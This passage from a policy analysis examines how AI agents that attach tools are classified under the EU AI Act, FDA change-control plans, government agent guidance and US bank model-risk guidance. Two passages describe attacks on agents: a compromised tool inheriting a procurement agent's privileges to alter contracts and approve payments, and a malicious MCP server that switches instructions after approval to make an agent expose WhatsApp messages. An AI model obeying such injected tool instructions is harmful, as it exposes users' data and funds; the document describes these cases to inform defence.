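Under the Act as written, adding a payment tool doesn't make the invoice agent high-risk, because paying a company's suppliers isn't among the uses in Annex III. Nannini and colleagues analyse an almost identical agent, which extracts data from invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment. They conclude that it would be high-risk only if it also dealt with creditworthiness. The company therefore needs no conformity assessment, before or after it adds the tool.

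The TrustX rubric, by contrast, puts the agent in the high tier. The results differ because the AI Act's high-risk class covers threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, while paying the wrong supplier mostly harms the company itself. The agent's legal class would stay the same even if it could empty the company's bank account. A company that used the Act's classes as its internal tiers would therefore miss the main danger of this tool.

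Some less dramatic tools would have more effect on the agent's legal position. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individual people, and some suppliers are sole traders. If the agent attached a tool that scored their credit, and the company used the scores to decide who could have an advance payment, the agent could become high-risk even though the tool only reads data. The email tool could trigger a separate duty under Article 50, which requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, so a supplier's employee who received the agent's emails might need to be told.

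Other laws apply regardless of the agent's class. Nannini and colleagues list data-protection law, because invoices contain people's details, and note that connecting an agent to a payment service can trigger EU payment rules. They recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of an agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. If the agent discovers tools at runtime, providers need to update that inventory whenever the tool list changes.

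### An office agent attaches a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a general office agent that reads documents, drafts emails and attaches tools. A customer uses the agent in every department. In the personnel department, the agent attaches a tool that ranks job applicants.

Annex III clearly covers this use, since it names systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Ranking people by their skills and experience is almost certainly profiling, so the exemption for low-risk systems wouldn't apply. Leaving the final choice to a recruiter wouldn't help either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The software company also couldn't easily argue that the ranking tool is separate from the agent. A lawyer interviewed by the legal news service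 Out-Law reads the draft as treating components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

Responsibility is also clear if the customer deliberately builds a recruitment tool on top of a general system. Schnurr describes a company that uses such a system to filter CVs and return a ranked shortlist. The company has changed the system's purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The maker of the ranking tool may also be a provider if the tool is itself an AI system sold for recruitment.

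The dispute is about the office agent's status before anyone attached the tool. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, a system presented as broadly useful, without consistent limits, counts as intended for high-risk uses too, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use.

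| How the provider presents the office agent | How the tool arrives | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for any office work, with no consistent limits | By either route | The software company, under the Commission's draft |
| Not for recruitment, in all materials | The customer attaches it for recruitment | The customer |
| Not for recruitment, in all materials | The agent finds and attaches it by itself | Unsettled |

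In the first row, the customer could share the responsibility if attaching the tool counted as a substantial modification.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated purpose to how people use an agent, but it welcomes the draft guidelines as much-needed clarity. The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, warns makers of office assistants that contractual exclusions won't protect them unless those exclusions have practical effect. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, goes further, arguing that when an employee uses a general agent to filter applications, the duties fall on the agent's provider because human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose.

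That argument seems sound for an agent sold for every kind of office work, but not for one whose provider has consistently ruled out recruitment. The Commission's remark about human involvement concerns people who oversee a system's decisions. When a deployer changes a system's purpose, Article 25 expressly makes the deployer responsible.

Schnurr worries about the opposite error. A low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers, which Schnurr considers out of proportion to the risk. For example, if personnel staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience, it is unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to count. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project behind this analysis. Still, few employers could carry out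 a conformity assessment just because someone had asked an assistant for a summary.

The last row of the table matters most for runtime discovery. Article 25 is written for cases where somebody changed the system's purpose, but in this row the agent picked the tool while pursuing a broader task, such as "help me fill this vacancy". Schnurr concludes that the provision doesn't suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance. One could blame the customer, which let its host attach unfamiliar tools, or the software company, which built an agent that would foreseeably attach them.

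Either party can avoid the question by enforcing the exclusion in software. Nannini and colleagues advise makers of general agent platforms to restrict high-risk uses both by contract and in the software, or to design for the strictest class they can foresee. For the office agent, the host could refuse any tool that evaluates people and deny the agent access to applicants' files. These limits would form an authority ceiling based on legal categories, and would be much better evidence of the provider's intention than a sentence in the terms of service.

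### Approving medical device changes in advance

US medical device law has a procedure for approving changes before they happen. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would slow updates to AI software, which manufacturers often want to retrain. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

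The FDA's guidance for devices with AI software divides the plan into three parts. The table gives an invented example for software that detects strokes on brain scans and a comparable plan for the invoice agent.

| Part of the plan | Stroke software | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of each change | Retrain on images from two named scanner models | Add a currency converter that runs inside the company |
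| Protocol for making and testing it | Test on images kept aside, and release only if the software misses no more strokes than before | Inspect the code and network access, replay old invoices, and attach only if no data leaves the company |
| Assessment of its effects | Benefits and risks of each change, and of both together | Benefits and risks of the converter, alone and with the other tools |

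Unlike the law, the FDA's guidance is not binding. It recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change outside the plan, or skip the agreed tests, generally has to apply again.

Open tool discovery conflicts with nearly every part of this. Nobody can describe a tool that doesn't exist yet or write a suitable test for it. A device manufacturer decides when to make a change, but an outside operator can change a tool at any time, even after it has been tested. The work of assessing joint effects also grows quickly with each optional tool.

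Even a well-planned change can have effects outside the plan. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system under a declared plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Because the estimates now mean something slightly different, the ward system may get worse at detecting patients in trouble, even though nobody has changed it. An agent's tools can depend on each other in the same way.

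A plan could instead set limits, such as an authority ceiling. This is probably too open-ended for the FDA, but it would suit the invoice agent, because the company that owns the agent doesn't need anyone's permission. The company could still borrow the protocol and connect a tool within the limits only after the tool passes tests the company wrote beforehand.

### What governments advise

Governments have also published guidance on agents that private companies are not legally required to follow. The most detailed is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. One of them, the US National Security Agency (NSA), published its own paper, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the same month. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary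 framework for governing agents.

| Source | Tools | Privileges | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | A list of approved tools and versions, verified regularly | The minimum for the task, checked at every request | Evaluate the agent under different tools, models and access |
| NSA | Caution about discovery at runtime, and local servers for private data | Separate zones for public and sensitive data | Keep an inventory of tools, versions and patches |
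| Singapore's framework | Access only to approved services | Limits on tools, data and autonomy, set in advance | Test before deployment and monitor afterwards |

The six agencies use an invented example to show the danger of assessing an agent only once. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when the agent starts work. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. Much the same could happen to the invoice agent with a payment tool.

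Several of the guidance's recommendations apply directly to risk tiers. An agent approved for low-risk tasks shouldn't be able to move into riskier ones by itself. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents also shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. The guidance recommends continuous evaluation but doesn't define how large a change in tools should trigger a reassessment.

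The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This makes more sense as advice on where to begin, because the same document recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding access in stages. It also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, including approval by both a person and several agents, which would be unnecessary if agents were only ever used for low-risk tasks. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the invoice agent even with its two original tools, because the agent reads a confidential ledger.

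The NSA's paper deals more directly with changing tools. It warns that a server that users have approved can often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction when a user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages through a different, trusted server.

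The paper advises caution about discovering tools at runtime unless the host can verify their origin or check authorisation. Verifying the origin wouldn't have been enough for the invoice agent, whose email tool came from the same operator as its mailbox reader. An authorisation check would have stopped the tool if the company had limited the agent's credential to reading. The NSA also recommends a proxy that restricts outgoing connections, which would help with tools on outside servers. The paper's comments on MCP sessions refer to the November 2025 specification, so some of them are out of date since the July revision.

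Singapore's framework puts the most emphasis on decisions before deployment. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses, limit what the agent can reach, and define when a person must approve an action. Together, these measures come close to an authority ceiling. The framework also makes organisations responsible for training the people who use agents, which matters if those people will be approving tools.

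The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several projects that could lead to more precise rules. In early 2026, it asked the public for information on securing agents, started an initiative on agent standards, and proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. It has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls, the one Microsoft's compositor uses, to systems with one or more agents. NIST's standards are voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies must use the underlying catalogue. The work on identity could help most with changing tools, because authority ceilings depend on narrow credentials.

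### Does US bank guidance leave out agents?

Banks have classified and reviewed their statistical models for years, but the current US guidance on model risk does not cover generative or agentic AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes such models in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving." It replaced SR 11-7, which dates from April 2011, long before companies used agents built on language models. Liu and colleagues state in their TrustX paper that both documents explicitly exclude generative and agentic AI, but SR 11-7 contains no such exclusion.

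SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it. Liu and colleagues also write that the two documents "help mandate" model risk management, which is therefore too strong for SR 26-2. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks still need controls for agents despite the exclusion. The same footnote says that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, and supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents, but had not yet done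 so. A bank that used the invoice agent would therefore have to decide for itself when a new tool requires another review, and be ready to defend that decision to its supervisor.
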